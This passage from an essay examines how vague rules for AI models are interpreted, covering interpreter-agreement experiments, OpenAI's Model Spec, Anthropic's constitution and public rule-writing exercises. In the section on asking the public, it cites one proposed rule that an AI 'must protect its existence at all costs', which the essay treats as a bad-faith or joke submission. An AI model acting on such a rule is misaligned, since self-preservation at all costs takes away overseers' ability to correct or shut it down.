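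He and colleagues argue that limiting interpreters to fewer strategies cannot increase the entropy. This holds when the verdict is unanimous, because the remaining interpreters still agree after any are removed, but it does not hold in general. If eleven of twelve interpreters agree and we keep only the dissenter and one other, the entropy rises from 0.41 to 1.

Their other method was to rewrite the rules. One model applied all twelve strategies, which made it twelve interpreters, while another model searched for wordings that they would agree about. If each interpreter simply answers yes or no, the average entropy also puts limits on how often the twelve failed to agree:

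| Rule, in brief | Entropy before | Entropy after | No unanimous verdict before | No unanimous verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty** | 0.265 | 0.027 | at least 26% | at most 7% |
| **Respect privacy, family and property** | 0.345 | 0.096 | at least 34% | at most 24% |
| **Respect freedom of thought and religion** | 0.317 | 0.051 | at least 31% | at most 13% |
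| **Minimise threats to humanity** | 0.413 | 0.033 | at least 41% | at most 8% |
| **Minimise long-term risks to humanity** | 0.337 | 0.016 | at least 33% | at most 4% |

These small changes of wording produced large improvements. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and for the rewrites in the table, most of them saw no substantial change of meaning. But one rewrite replaced the rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture with a rule that it must not "promote or condone" torture. A response unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, obeys the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. The rewrite seems to have increased agreement partly by removing this demanding reading. Few people will object, but removing it was a decision about what the rule requires, and a program designed to increase agreement proposed it. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent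 judgments need not match what the rule's author intended.

The experiment also can't show which interpretations are admissible. Its interpreters were all language models, and the panel of five came from only three developers, so the models may have agreed because their training was similar. He et al. call an interpretation reasonable if it relies on the text, has logical support and doesn't contradict itself. An interpretation could meet these criteria even if neither the text's author nor the people affected would accept it.

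### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's published rules on ambiguity mostly tell a model to find the best reading rather than wait until all readings agree. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), which OpenAI replaced in October 2026, the assistant should consider what the higher authority and the overall purpose imply. OpenAI's own rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. This is closer to the whale-oil court's approach than to supertruth.

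Some passages come closer to a unanimity rule. If a user's preferences about side effects remain unclear, the assistant should make reasonable assumptions while "ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios". That resembles doing only what is permissible on all precisifications. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended response is to offer to archive them instead. Archiving does little harm however one reads "promotional", because the user can get any email back. Other passages give different rules. An agent that is unsure of its user's goals should minimise the expected harm from mistakes it can't undo, which is a form of averaging. If two of OpenAI's most basic principles conflict, the agent should do nothing.

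OpenAI also limits who can change the list of readings. The assistant should generally assume that a user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and shouldn't ask trivial questions. That removes most eccentric readings before they can block an action. The assistant also shouldn't let a user's arguments, or its own earlier messages, affect how it interprets higher-level principles. This makes it harder for either of them to argue away an inconvenient reading. It also complicates the running score, in which an agent's earlier decisions limit its later ones. A company that wanted its assistant to follow its earlier decisions would have to add them as instructions with their own authority.

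OpenAI still both writes the document and decides how to interpret it. According to the company, any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Among other reasons, the company revises the text when it finds that different reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour. The document's statement of goals is meant to help when it is unclear how the document applies.

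OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions are silent. The new version has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If every admissible precisification already gives the right answer to an example, it can't help anyone choose between them, because that requires a ruling on a borderline case.

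Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution with a much longer one in January 2026. Where the text needs interpreting, Anthropic asks Claude for the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, in light of the wording, Anthropic's explanations and its broader intentions. This is again a search for one best reading. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic intends these for flagrant cases, where Claude would clearly and knowingly be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely that it would be. Anthropic leaves less clear cases to Claude's overall judgment. This resembles a rule that a duty binds only when it definitely applies, except that such a rule would set a fixed default action for the other cases.

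### Asking the public

Developers have also asked the public to help write rules for their models. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. He and colleagues report that the participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers grouped like-minded voters, kept the statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the groups, and turned them into a "public constitution". Anthropic found that a model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules, and was about as capable. OpenAI's early pilot studies also involved about 1,000 people, who reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that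 these studies led to some changes in the Model Spec, though the participants weren't yet representative.

These exercises show that the public can help write rules, but they reveal little about precisifications because people mostly voted on general wording. Vague language makes agreement easier, as He and colleagues point out about legislation, because each supporter can read it as they prefer. Two people may both vote for "the AI should respect privacy" even if only one of them thinks parents may read a sixteen-year-old's messages. The organisers would learn more by asking whether parents may read those messages.

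A large panel is more likely to include rare readings, but it also makes a unanimity rule harder to apply. If 2 per cent of the public hold a certain reading, a random panel of 30 has only a 45 per cent chance of including any of them, while a panel of 1,000 almost certainly will. But the larger panel will also include more people who are joking or confused. One proposal in the Anthropic project was that the AI "must protect its existence at all costs". He and colleagues warn that such exercises need better ways to tell bad-faith proposals from unpopular but legitimate views. A few joke proposals need not change the result of a majority vote, but under a unanimity rule somebody has to remove every one of them.

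### "Admissible" is vague too

However the company divides these powers, some readings will be borderline cases of "admissible". Fine accepts this. If Herbert is a borderline case of "bald", James, who has slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Similarly, if it is unclear whether p₁ is strict enough to be eccentric, it is also unclear whether b is definitely releasable, because b is definitely releasable if we leave p₁ out but not if we include it. Fine's solution is to consider every admissible way of drawing up the list, then every admissible way of drawing up the list of lists, and so on, but "admissible" comes back at each level. A designer has to stop somewhere, and could write two lists, a short one of readings that nobody seriously disputes and a longer one that adds the doubtful ones. The assistant would release a document by itself only if every reading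 on the longer list made it releasable. If every reading on the short list did but some doubtful reading did not, as with b when p₁ is in doubt, the assistant would ask the manager. Where the longer list ends would still be arbitrary, but it would be in writing, with a date and the name of the person who could change it.
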